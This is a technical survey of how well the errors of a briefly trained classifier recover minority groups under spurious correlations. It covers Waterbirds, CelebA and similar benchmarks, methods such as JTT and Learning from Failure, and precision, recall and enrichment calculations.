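# How well misclassified training examples recover minority groups as a spurious correlation nears completeness

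## Shortcuts, conflicting examples and the idea of an error set

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. A network that has to recognise birds may learn to recognise the places where people photograph them, which works on most photographs. Researchers use several names for the problem, including spurious correlation, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect (after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by responding to unrelated cues). Delzer and Bender (2026) note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* that researchers who use one name mostly cite others who use the same name.

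Some methods for removing a shortcut start from the error set, the training examples that an ordinary model misclassifies. A second model then gives these examples more weight, in the hope that they contradict the shortcut. How well the error set captures contradicting examples depends a good deal on how many the data contain, and often there are very few.

### Four groups of birds

The usual test case is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of one set of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. The task is to say whether the bird is a waterbird (a gull, a puffin, a mallard) or a landbird. The background shows either water or forest, and in the training data it matches the bird 95% of the time. There are 4,795 training images, and Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*,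 gives the count for each combination:

| Group | Training images | Background matches the bird? |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | yes |
| Landbird on water | 184 | no |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | no |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | yes |

A group is all the examples that share one combination of label and shortcut value, so Waterbirds has four. An example is aligned if its label matches what the shortcut predicts, like a landbird in a forest, and conflicting if it doesn't, like a gull in a forest. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) draws the same distinction based on whether a rule that used only the shortcut would classify the example correctly. The minority groups are the ones made up of conflicting examples.

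With more than two labels it can be less obvious which combinations conflict. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, use a ratio. For a label $y$ and a shortcut value $a$, they compute

$$B(y,a) = \frac{P(a \mid y)}{P(a)}$$

and count the pair as aligned if the ratio is above 1 and as conflicting if it is below 1. Land backgrounds make up 74% of Waterbirds but 95% of the landbird images, which gives a ratio of about 1.3. Only 5% of the waterbird images have a land background, and the ratio there is about 0.07.

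The conflict share, π, is the fraction of training examples that are conflicting. In Waterbirds it is (184 + 56) / 4,795, or 5.0%. As long as π is above zero, the correlation is incomplete and the data contain some evidence, even if only a little, that the background does not determine the label. When π is zero, the correlation is complete, and a rule based on the background gives the same answer as a rule based on the bird for every training image, so the labels cannot be used to choose between them.

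The worst group is the group on which an ordinarily trained model is least accurate, and it is often only one of several minority groups. In Waterbirds it is usually the 56 waterbirds on land, which are 1.2% of the data, but the gap in accuracy between them and landbirds on water varies. Kumar's ordinary model scored 57.3% on waterbirds on land and 77.8% on landbirds on water, while Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, got 72.6% and 73.3%. An error set can therefore recover the worst group well and conflicting examples in general less well, or the reverse.

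### Why ordinary training fails the small groups

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, looks for the model parameters θ that make the average loss over all $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Each training example counts equally, so a group's influence is proportional to its size. In Waterbirds, a rule that uses only the background classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 images correctly (95%) and misclassifies the 240 in which the bird and background conflict. To classify those correctly too, a network has to learn what a waterbird looks like or memorise the 240 images.

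Large networks are quite capable of memorising them. Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on other photographs, and trained it further until it classified every Waterbirds training image correctly. On test images its average accuracy was 97.3%. Its worst-group accuracy, the test accuracy on the group where it did worst, was 60.0%. (The average weights each group by its share of the training data, so the minority groups account for about a twentieth of it.)

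The damage grows as conflicting examples get rarer. Nam and colleagues measured this on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit usually appears in its own colour. They tested on images where colour and digit were unrelated. An ordinarily trained network scored 77.6% when 5% of the training examples were conflicting, 62.3% at 2%, 50.3% at 1% and 35.3% at 0.5%.

If every training example came with a group label, an easy repair would be to show the network the small groups more often. Kumar did this on Waterbirds with the true group labels, and worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 85.8% in a single run. But someone has to know that the shortcut exists and then label the examples. Liu and colleagues give the example of online comments, where an annotator would have to mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions. To sort 2,595 photographs of human actions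 by whether the setting was typical, Nam and colleagues paid crowd workers to answer yes-or-no questions about each picture and draw a box around the part that revealed the setting. Doing the same for the 162,770 training photographs of CelebA, a celebrity face dataset, would take far more work, whereas building an error set takes one extra training run.

### The assumption: shortcuts come first

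The case for error sets rests on an assumption about the order in which networks learn. A model of limited capacity, or one that trains only briefly, is supposed to pick up the shortcut before it picks up the real task. Stop it at that point and its mistakes should be the conflicting examples. The model that someone trains for this purpose is the identification model, $\hat f_{\text{id}}$, and in the notation of Liu and colleagues the error set is

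$$E = \{(x_i, y_i) : \hat f_{\text{id}}(x_i) \neq y_i\}.$$

The best early evidence comes from the loss curves of Nam and colleagues. On Colored MNIST and a similar dataset of objects, the loss on aligned examples dropped quickly towards zero. The loss on conflicting examples rose at first and started to fall only when the aligned loss was near zero. So for a period in training, the two kinds of example have very different losses.

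This happens only if the shortcut is easier to learn than the task. Nam and colleagues showed this by training networks to name either the digit or the colour in images where the two were correlated, with equal strength in both cases. When the network had to name the digit, its accuracy on images without the correlation was 50.3%, against 96.4% for a network whose training data also lacked it. When the network had to name the colour, which is easier to learn, the figures were 99.97% and 100%. The curves for aligned and conflicting examples were then almost indistinguishable, so an error set would not separate the two groups.

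This period also ends as training continues. The fully trained ResNet-50 above classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, so its error set would be empty. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped the same kind of network early, it classified 7.1% of the worst group's training images correctly. When they instead used a much stronger penalty on large weights, which limits the network's capacity, the figure was 35.7%. Both methods leave most of the worst group in the error set, and early stopping leaves nearly all of it.

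Even if the identification model gets the conflicting examples wrong, it may not get the aligned ones right, and the same experiment gives some reason to doubt that it does. The early-stopped network misclassified 13.8% of the training images, roughly 660, when only 240 images conflict. That figure may be too high for the finished model, which did better than this on test images. But even at its test error rate of 6.2%, it would make about 300 errors, more than the conflicting examples could account for.

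No one has fully explained why the assumption holds when it does. Liu and colleagues leave open why briefly trained models learn shortcuts so consistently in their datasets. Nam and colleagues point to a parallel with work on wrong labels, where networks fit common patterns first and random ones later. The parallel is plausible, and it implies that an identification model may treat mislabelled and conflicting images much alike.

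### The other datasets

Standard Waterbirds has a single, small share of conflicting examples. Most of the evidence on rarer conflicting examples comes from other datasets. The sizes below for CelebA and MultiNLI are from Sagawa and colleagues. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) lists exact counts for Colored MNIST, BFFHQ, Dogs & Cats and BAR. The descriptions of fur colour are from *Debiasing Classifiers by Amplifying Bias with Latent Diffusion and Large Language Models* (2024).

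| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | A case against the shortcut | Conflict share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | Blond man | Fixed; 1,387 blond men in 162,770 photographs |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | Negation words such as "never" | Entailed sentence with a negation | Fixed; 1,521 such pairs in 206,175 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of a demographic identity | Harmless comment that mentions one | Fixed; 16 overlapping groups |
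| Colored MNIST | Which digit | Colour | Green zero, when most zeros are red | Adjustable; 249 to 2,449 conflicting in 55,000 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Which object | Image corruption such as frost or fog | Object with another class's corruption | Adjustable; 0.5% to 5% |
| BFFHQ | Young or old face | Gender | Young man, old woman | Adjustable; 96 to 960 conflicting in 19,200 |
| Dogs & Cats | Dog or cat | Fur colour (bright dogs, dark cats) | Dark dog, bright cat | Adjustable; 80 or 452 conflicting beside 8,037 aligned |
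| BAR | Which of six actions | Place | Climbing away from a rock wall | Zero in the original; 14 or 85 conflicting beside 1,761 aligned in later versions |

The common settings for the adjustable datasets are 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% conflicting examples. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) used them for both Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10. These percentages are nominal. The "5%" version of Colored MNIST has 4.5% conflicting examples and the "0.5%" version has 0.45%, presumably because a randomly chosen colour is the digit's usual one about a tenth of the time.

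The percentages can also make the datasets look more alike than they are. One percent of BAR is 14 photographs. Colored MNIST at 0.5% has 249 conflicting images, but its ten digits and ten colours make 90 minority groups, so each group averages fewer than three images.

The conflict share is not clearly defined for MultiNLI and CivilComments. Liu and colleagues divide the groups of Waterbirds and CelebA into aligned and conflicting, but say there is no clear way to do so for MultiNLI, which has three labels, or CivilComments, which has eight identities that can occur together. Conflicting groups are also not always rare. CelebA's second minority group, women who are not blond, is far larger than its group of blond men.

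### From 2020 to 2026

Learning from Failure (2020) trained two networks side by side and gave more weight in the second to examples that were hard for the first. Just Train Twice (JTT) simplified this in 2021 to two separate training runs with a fixed error set in between. *Combating Unknown Bias with Effective Bias-Conflicting Scoring and Gradient Alignment* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) judged the quality of the conflicting examples that such methods identified "far from satisfactory". In 2025, Dharmasiri and colleagues tested five measures of example difficulty as detectors of conflicting examples. Two of them, one based on a trained model's errors and one on its uncertainty, clearly beat chance on all five datasets compared. Delzer and Bender describe JTT among current approaches in 2026, though they test other methods, and warn that tuning becomes unreliable when the validation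 data contain hardly any minority examples. Kumar objects that someone has to choose when to stop the identification model, and in practice does so with group-labelled validation data, which the method was meant to avoid. JTT's own results support his objection. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 86.7% when Liu and colleagues tuned it for the worst group and 62.5% when they tuned it for the average.

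### What is left to find

When 5% of the training examples are conflicting, an identification model has a fair number of them to misclassify. At 0.5%, BFFHQ has only 96, and a model that misclassifies 1% of the aligned faces adds about 190 errors that are not conflicting examples. At 0%, none of the errors can be conflicting examples. Yet when Nam and colleagues ran Learning from Failure on the original BAR, where by design every training photograph shows an action in its typical place, average test accuracy rose from 51.9% to 63.0%. They attributed the gain to extra weight on relatively hard training examples, which cannot have been conflicting ones unless the crowd workers let some through. What, then, does the error set contain when conflicting examples make up 5%, 0.5% or none of the data?

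## How to build an error set

How well an error set recovers minority groups depends a good deal on how it is built. Every method needs an identification model that relies on the shortcut, a score for each example, and a cut-off above which an example is flagged. JTT makes the simplest choice for each, and later methods mostly change one or two of these choices.

### Train briefly, then collect the errors

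JTT's first stage trains a network normally for T epochs (passes through the training data) and then collects the training examples the network misclassifies. The main decision is how large to make T.

If T is too small, the network also gets many aligned examples wrong. For example, a Waterbirds network that still called every image a landbird early in training would misclassify all 1,113 waterbirds. Only 56 of those (5.0%) conflict with their background, the same share as in the whole dataset, and the error set would include none of the 184 landbirds on water.

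If the first network trains for too many epochs (T), it memorises the conflicting examples and the error set empties. Liu and colleagues limited T for this reason. On Waterbirds they tried values between 20 and 100 epochs. The second network's worst-group accuracy was high when T was between 40 and 60 and lower outside that range.

A good T for one dataset can be far off for another. Using group-labelled validation data, they chose 60 epochs for Waterbirds, 1 for CelebA and 2 for MultiNLI and CivilComments. Much of the difference comes from dataset size. Waterbirds is so small that 60 epochs amount to about 4,500 weight updates, while one epoch of CelebA takes about 1,270. Later methods that stop early use similar numbers of updates. Lee and colleagues train for 1,000 updates on every dataset. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (Jung, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses 5 epochs,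 chosen to fall between 500 and 2,000 updates. So it is probably better to start from a number of updates than a number of epochs, though the right number still depends on the learning rate and on whether the network is pretrained.

Computing the set once, or at least rarely, also seems best. Liu and colleagues tried replacing it during the second stage with the second network's current errors. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1% when they did this every 10 epochs and 88.6% every 50, against 86.7% for standard JTT. Presumably the second network soon classifies the flagged examples correctly, so they leave the set while upweighting them would still help.

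### Keeping the identification model on the shortcut

Several methods change the training itself, to prolong the period in which the network has learned the shortcut but not yet the exceptions.

Learning from Failure does it with a different loss function, the generalised cross-entropy. If $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the example's label, the loss and its gradient are

$$L_{\text{GCE}} = \frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{GCE}}}{\partial \theta} = p_y^{\,q}\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial \theta}$$

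where $L_{\text{CE}} = -\log p_y$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss and $q$ is a number between 0 and 1. The gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by $p_y^{\,q}$, so examples that the network already gets right count for more. With $q = 0.5$, an example with $p_y = 0.95$ keeps 97% of its usual gradient and one with $p_y = 0.05$ keeps 22%. Aligned examples are easy once the network has found the shortcut, so they come to dominate the training.

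As $q$ approaches 0, the factor approaches 1 and the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. Liu and colleagues tuned Learning from Failure for comparison and found that the best $q$ was 0.5 on Waterbirds and CelebA but 0.00001 on CivilComments, which effectively turns the mechanism off.

Learning from Failure has no fixed error set. With $f_B$ as its biased network and $f_D$ as its second, the weight of each example in the second is

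$$w(x) = \frac{L_{\text{CE}}(f_B(x), y)}{L_{\text{CE}}(f_B(x), y) + L_{\text{CE}}(f_D(x), y)}.$$

The weight is close to 1 when the biased network does badly on an example and the second network does well. Anyone who wants a set rather than weights can rank examples by the biased network's loss and choose a cut-off.

The weakness of this loss is that examples whose gradient is cut to 22% still train the network. Lee and colleagues compared a network trained with generalised cross-entropy to one trained directly on labels for the shortcut, with 1% of the examples conflicting. The network trained with generalised cross-entropy did better on test images where the shortcut was useless, so it had learned some of the real task. They then used the true labels to remove 80% of the conflicting examples from the training data of an identification model with the ordinary loss. On BFFHQ, this raised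 the test accuracy of the network trained after it from 62.1% to 79.4%. When they removed 80% of the aligned examples as well, accuracy fell to 69.1%. So the identification model needs many aligned examples and as few conflicting ones as possible.

Someone building an error set does not know in advance which examples to remove, so BiasEnsemble makes a first guess using five networks. It trains each one briefly with generalised cross-entropy from a different random start. It then removes an example as conflicting if at least three of the networks give its label a probability $p_y$ below 0.99. The final identification model trains on the remaining examples.

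The method uses five networks because a shortcut such as gender has many visible parts. Lee and colleagues found that one network relied mainly on the lips and another on the hairstyle, so each had low confidence on different faces. On Colored MNIST, a single network kept 84% of the aligned examples on average, with a standard deviation of 11 points between runs, while the vote of five kept 99.96%. On BFFHQ, voting cut the share of aligned faces removed from 15.5% to 7.8%, but did not increase the share of conflicting faces caught, which stayed at about 76%.

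Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*, clean the training data continuously instead. In each batch, the network trains only on examples for which $p_y$ is above a threshold η. Some conflicting examples still get through, and once the network has memorised one, its confidence keeps that example in the training. To break this loop they train two networks with the same design and different random starts, and compare them on each example:

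- If both networks are confident, both train on the example as usual.
- If neither is confident, both skip it.
- If only one is confident, it has probably memorised the example. That network takes a step in the opposite direction, which raises its loss on the example, and the other network skips it.

Each example's score is 1 minus the average of the two networks' $p_y$, computed after every epoch and then averaged across epochs. Conflicting examples usually score high early in training and lower later, as the networks memorise them, so the average retains some of the early difference without anyone having to pick the best epoch.

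The method replaces T with η, which also has to be chosen with some care. Zhao and colleagues used 0.9 for two-class tasks, 0.5 for Colored MNIST and 0.1 for Corrupted CIFAR-10. If η is too low, the networks train on conflicting examples, whose scores then fall. If it is too high, the networks never train on the harder aligned examples, which then look like conflicting ones. Results on Colored MNIST changed little for values of η near 0.5.

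### How much each step helps

Zhao and colleagues also measured what each of these steps adds. They ranked all training examples by score and computed the average precision. At each conflicting example in the ranking, this measure takes the fraction of examples so far that are conflicting, then averages these fractions. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores roughly the share of conflicting examples, here 2% and 1%. Their version of CelebA has equal numbers of blond and non-blond people.

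| How they trained and scored | Colored MNIST, π = 2% | Biased CelebA, π = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.0 | 13.3 |
| Early stopping, as in JTT | 45.6 | 47.9 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 37.0 | 27.8 |
| Ordinary training, averaged over epochs | 53.8 | 46.5 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, averaged over epochs | 89.3 | 52.1 |
| Confident examples only, averaged over epochs | 95.0 | 61.5 |
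| The same with two networks (full method) | 98.8 | 67.6 |

Averaging over epochs does about as well as early stopping and doesn't require choosing T. It also makes generalised cross-entropy far more useful, especially on Colored MNIST. That combination is a sensible default because it needs only one training run and a record of the scores. The second network adds 4 to 6 points for roughly twice the computation. Using four networks on Colored MNIST raised the figure only from 98.8% to 99.0%.

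The method's inventors ran these tests themselves, using one conflict share per dataset and choosing η separately for each. Still, the methods rank in much the same order on digits and on photographs, and the gaps between them are large. The photographs are harder, and even the full method falls well short of a clean separation on them.

### Where to put the cut-off

Turning a ranking into an error set requires a cut-off. Suppose the score is $1 - p_y$. In a two-class task, JTT's rule of flagging every misclassified example amounts to a cut-off of 0.5. Zhao and colleagues use 0.8. BiasEnsemble leaves an example unflagged only if $p_y$ is at least 0.99, so its cut-off is in effect 0.01.

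The cut-offs differ so much because the sets have different uses. Zhao and colleagues prioritize precision (the fraction of flagged examples that are conflicting) because their second stage depends on examples being flagged correctly. On biased CelebA, their cut-off gave 79.1% precision and 50.0% recall, so it found half of the conflicting photographs.

BiasEnsemble removes the examples it flags from the training data for another identification model, so a false flag removes only one of many aligned examples. On BFFHQ with 1% conflicting examples, the percentages above imply that it flags about 145 conflicting faces and 1,480 aligned ones. More than nine in ten flagged faces are therefore aligned, which would make a poor error set for retraining, but 92% of the aligned faces remain for the identification model. The exact cut-off did not matter much for this purpose. When Lee and colleagues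 varied the required confidence from 0.9 to 0.999, the second network's accuracy on BFFHQ stayed between 72.3% and 75.1%, compared with 69.2% without BiasEnsemble.

If a method ranks examples poorly, a strict cut-off can make the error set precise only by leaving out most of the minority examples. Zhao and colleagues adjusted the cut-offs on biased CelebA so that every method had a precision of about 79%. Recall was 1.5% for ordinary training, 20.6% for early stopping and 50.0% for the full method. On Colored MNIST, early stopping reached a precision of 96.4% but flagged only 2.2% of the conflicting digits.

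### Signals other than misclassification

The simplest alternative is to take the examples with the highest loss. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, select the k highest-loss examples in each class, along with the k lowest-loss ones to represent the majority. They compute the loss on held-out data, which the network cannot have memorised, so they can use a fully trained network and do not need to choose T. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the share of minority examples among those selected rose as the selection became stricter.

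The price is that k fixes the size of the set, whatever the data contain. With k = 100 on the Waterbirds training images, at most 56 of the 100 selected waterbirds could be conflicting. Held-out data are also usually smaller than training data, so they hold fewer conflicting examples to find. (Ghaznavi and colleagues choose k without group labels.)

#### Self-influence

Self-influence is an estimate of how much the loss on an example would rise if the network had trained without it. With $g$ as the gradient of the loss on that example and $H$ as the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, it is

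$$I_{\text{self}} = g^\top H^{-1} g.$$

Researchers have already used it to find wrong labels. If a dog is labelled as a cat, the other cat examples don't help the network predict "cat" for it, so a network trained without that example would no longer make that prediction.

It works less well for conflicting examples. When Jung and colleagues flagged as many examples as there were conflicting ones, precision with fully trained networks was mostly below 25%. They explain this with the example of a gull photographed in a desert. The picture conflicts with the shortcut but still looks like the other gulls, so a network that has partly learned what gulls look like can classify it without having trained on it. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, precision fell during training at every share of conflicting examples from 0.5% to 5%.

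To fix this, they measure self-influence after 5 epochs of training with generalised cross-entropy, before the network has learned much about gulls. They compute it for the last layer only, because $H$ is too large for the whole network. They list the top 100 examples in each class for each of three random starts, then keep only the examples that appear in all three lists. This last step raised precision by 16% on average, and it matters most when conflicting examples are rare. Colored MNIST at 0.5% has only 249 conflicting examples, so they can make up at most 25% of a list of 1,000 (100 for each digit).

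#### Outliers among the features

Other methods use a network's features, the numbers it computes from an image just before it predicts a class. If the network relies on the shortcut, aligned examples of a class should have similar features that differ from those of the conflicting examples.

In *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection*, Pastore, Ciranni and colleagues (2024) use a standard outlier detector, the one-class support vector machine. They train a network with generalised cross-entropy, sampling the classes equally if their sizes differ, and fit one detector per class to the features of the examples that the network classifies correctly. The share of each class they flag is half the network's error rate on that class, so if it misclassifies 10%, they flag the most unusual 5%. The halving is a rule of thumb, but it allows for the possibility that many of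 the errors are not conflicting examples.

They report an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.70 on Waterbirds, against 0.42 for JTT, though the comparison figures come from other publications. When they fitted a single detector to all classes instead of one per class, the final network's accuracy on conflicting BFFHQ faces fell from 68.3% to 59.7%.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, need no detector. They average the features of each class to get its centroid, $C_k$, and compute for each example

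$$d(x) = \lVert x - C_y\rVert^2 - \min_{u \neq y}\lVert x - C_u\rVert^2.$$

The method flags an example when $d$ is positive, meaning that the example is closer to another class's centroid than to its own. The network can be fully trained.

They also prove when this works in a simple model with two classes. Let the label $y$ and the shortcut $a$ each be +1 or −1, and let them disagree in a fraction π of the examples. The features are $Ba$, $y$ and some noise, so $B$ is the strength of the shortcut relative to the task. The two centroids are then $\pm((1-2\pi)B,\ 1,\ 0)$, and the distance works out as

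$$d = -4\left[(1-2\pi)B^2\,ay + 1\right].$$

For aligned examples $ay = 1$, so $d$ is always negative. For conflicting examples $ay = -1$, and $d$ is positive only if $(1-2\pi)B^2 > 1$. When 5% of the examples are conflicting, the shortcut has to be about 5% stronger than the task feature for the method to separate the two kinds of example. If it is, the separation is perfect; otherwise the method flags nothing. The condition gets slightly easier to meet as π shrinks, because the conflicting examples pull the centroids together less. Real features are much messier, but a weak shortcut can still leave some classes with no flagged examples, as Li and colleagues note, and they leave those classes out when they estimate the shortcut's effect.

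An example can also lie near the wrong centroid for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. To filter these examples out, the method applies a learned rescaling of the features that shrinks the differences between flagged and unflagged examples of the same class. Retraining uses only the flagged examples that then move back towards their own class.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* that a single set of features still gives a noisy result, in which unrelated examples dilute the conflicting ones. They apply the same distance rule to features from several other pretrained networks, where the shortcut may stand out more. They keep an example only if it is also an outlier in the original network and returns to its own class after the rescaling there, and they give more weight to examples that pass in several feature spaces.

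#### Flips under blur

The newest signal can be used on the training data after the network has fully converged, when an ordinary error set would be empty. Kumar blurs each Waterbirds training image over an area about a tenth of its width and flags the image if the predicted class changes. This takes two runs of the network per image and needs no T or score cut-off. The idea is that the network classifies aligned images by a general rule and conflicting ones by memorised details, which the blur removes.

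| Group | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 7.3% |
| Landbird on water | 70.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 69.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 3.5% |

In total this flags 462 images, of which 169 are conflicting, giving a precision of 36.6% and a recall of 70.4%. The F1 score is 0.48, a little above JTT's and well below the outlier detector's, although the three set-ups differ.

The test may work for the simpler reason that blur removes the details of the bird and leaves the colours of the background, so a network that relies on backgrounds changes its answer when the two conflict. If so, the test would do worse with a shortcut that is a fine detail, such as the pixel noise in some versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10. Kumar tested one dataset with one random start and did not vary the amount of blur. That amount probably acts as a cut-off, since a stronger blur should change more predictions.

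### When the shortcut is no easier than the task

Nearly all these methods need a shortcut that is easier to learn than the task. Li and colleagues objected in 2025 that this condition fails when the task itself is easier to learn, as when Nam and colleagues had networks classify images by colour instead of by digit.

Li and colleagues also swapped the task and the shortcut on CelebA. An ordinary network's worst-group accuracy was 47.2% when the task was hair colour and the shortcut was gender, and 90.6% when these were reversed. In the reversed case, their method raised worst-group accuracy to 92.4% but lowered average accuracy from 98.6% to 95.8%. An error set would help little here because the ordinary network already does well on its worst group.

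Shortcuts of intermediate strength are difficult because they can do harm without showing up clearly in the errors or the features. Li and colleagues accept that their method may not work well with weaker shortcuts. Training on two versions of a dataset can show how much easier the shortcut is to recognise than the object. Zhao and colleagues trained a network on a version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 in which 99% of the images were aligned, and it scored 99.6% on aligned test images. When corruption and object were unrelated in the training data, the score was 79.5%. The first network was evidently recognising the corruption, which is easier than recognising the object. This check is only available to someone who knows the shortcut, because making the second training set requires that knowledge.

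The network may also rely on a different shortcut from the one people have in mind. Li and colleagues warned in 2026 that which shortcut it learns can depend on its design or even its random initialization. The error set may then contain exactly the examples that contradict the network's shortcut and still miss most of the labelled minority groups.

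## How to score an error set when the groups are known

Benchmark datasets come with group labels, which make it possible to count the minority examples in an error set. Recall (R) is the fraction of the target groups' examples that are in the set, and precision is the fraction of the set that belongs to the target groups. Neither means much alone, because flagging every training example gives 100% recall, and flagging a single minority example, such as a gull in a forest, gives 100% precision.

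Accuracy, the fraction of examples correctly included in or left out of the error set, is no substitute. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026), which is about finding rare kinds of document, notes that a classifier that never flags anything has an accuracy of 1 − π. On Waterbirds that is 95.0%, slightly higher than the accuracy of JTT's error set (about 94.5%, by the reconstruction below).

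### Why precision depends on the conflict share

Take a dataset of $n$ examples and let the target be all the conflicting ones. There are $\pi n$ of them, and a fraction R ends up in the error set, which makes $\pi R n$ correct flags. The other $(1-\pi)n$ examples are aligned, and a fraction F of those ends up in the set too, which adds $(1-\pi)Fn$ false flags. F is the false-flag rate; textbooks such as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) call it the false positive rate. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels $n$:

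$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

For a narrower target, such as the worst group alone, π becomes that group's share of the data, and F has to cover all other examples, including those in the other minority groups.

Kumar's blur test of August 2026, for example, flagged 169 of the 240 conflicting Waterbirds images and 293 of the 4,555 aligned ones, so π is 0.050, R is 0.704 and F is 0.064:

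$$\frac{0.050 \times 0.704}{0.050 \times 0.704 + 0.950 \times 0.064} \approx 0.37$$

Because there are 19 aligned images for every conflicting one, even a false-flag rate of 6.4% produces more false flags than correct ones.

The same formula is easier to use as odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{R}{F}$$

Before the test, the odds that a random image conflicts are 1 to 19. The test multiplies them by R/F, which here is 11. Since R/F does not contain π, it is a fairer way than precision to compare error sets from datasets with different conflict shares. (R and F may themselves change as conflicting examples become rarer, which is the subject of a later section.)

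Precision has to be measured on the training data, or on data with the same conflict share. Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds validation set much more balanced than the training set, with half of each kind of bird on each background. If the blur test had the same R and F on those images, its precision would be 0.704 / (0.704 + 0.064), or 92%, instead of 37%.

### Enrichment

Liu and colleagues also report the enrichment of each group, which is its precision divided by its share of the training data. If a group makes up 1.2% of the data and 19.1% of the error set, its enrichment is 15.9. A random set of examples would have an enrichment of about 1 for every group.

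There is an equivalent form that uses recall. With $|E|$ as the number of examples in the error set and $R_g$ as the recall for group $g$,

$$\text{enrichment}_g = \frac{\text{precision}_g}{\text{share}_g} = \frac{R_g}{|E|/n}.$$

The second form shows that a group with twice the enrichment of another also has twice the recall, because $|E|/n$ is the same for every group. Recall cannot exceed 100%, so enrichment cannot exceed $n/|E|$. A small set can therefore reach a higher enrichment than a large one while missing most of the group.

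### JTT's scores for the worst group

In 2021, Liu and colleagues scored JTT's error sets against only the group on which an ordinary model did worst. The table gives their figures. For comparison, the last column, which is not from their paper, gives the enrichment from a much cruder error set that contains every training example with the same label as the worst group. That set has a recall of 100%, and its enrichment is 1 divided by the label's share of the data. The shares follow from the class ratios listed for the four datasets in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024).

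| Dataset | Worst group | Share of data | Recall | Precision | Enrichment | Enrichment from flagging the whole class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% | 15.9 | 4.3 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% | 10.4 | 6.7 |
| MultiNLI | Neutral pairs with a negation | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments that mention Christians | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% | 8.6 | 8.9 |

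Recall is high, except on MultiNLI, and precision is low. With a target this small, precision depends mostly on the size of the error set, because it equals recall times the size of the target divided by the size of the set. JTT's Waterbirds set contains about 257 images, so precision would be only 21.8% even if the set included all 56 waterbirds on land. Its actual precision of 19.1% is good relative to that limit.

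By the same relation, the CelebA error set contains about 9% of the training data, the CivilComments set about 11% and the MultiNLI set about 30%. The MultiNLI set is hardly selective, and its precision is very low because the identification model misclassified many ordinary sentence pairs.

JTT does less well when compared with flagging a whole class. Its enrichment is far higher than the flagged class's on Waterbirds and moderately higher on CelebA. On MultiNLI, JTT has lower recall and lower enrichment, although without group labels nobody would know to flag the neutral pairs rather than one of the other two classes.

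On CivilComments, the error set and the list of toxic comments score almost the same, and the breakdown by group suggests that they may be nearly the same set. All eight groups of toxic comments have an enrichment between 8.48 and 8.58, and none of the eight groups of harmless comments exceeds 0.09. The toxic comments and the error set each make up about 11% of all comments. JTT's recall is 96.9%, but listing every toxic comment would give 100% without an identification model. Harmless comments that mention an identity also contradict the shortcut, but the error set contains about 1% or less of them for each identity.

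### Rebuilding the Waterbirds error set

Liu and colleagues report enrichments rather than counts for the Waterbirds error set, but we can calculate the set's composition from the enrichments and the group sizes.

1. The set contains 87.5% of the 56 waterbirds on land, which is 49 images.
2. Those 49 images are 19.1% of the set, so the set has 49 / 0.191 ≈ 257 images.
3. Each other group's share of the set is its enrichment multiplied by its share of the data. For landbirds on water this is 6.97 × 3.8% = 26.5%, and 26.5% of 257 is 68 images.

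| Group | Training images | Share of data | Enrichment | Share of error set | Images in error set | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 15.92 | 19.1% | 49 | 87.5% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 6.97 | 26.5% | 68 | 37% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 2.40 | 52.8% | 136 | 13% |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 0.02 | 1.5% | 4 | 0.1% |

Against both minority groups together, the scores are

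$$R = \frac{49+68}{56+184} = \frac{117}{240} \approx 49\%, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{117}{257} \approx 46\%.$$

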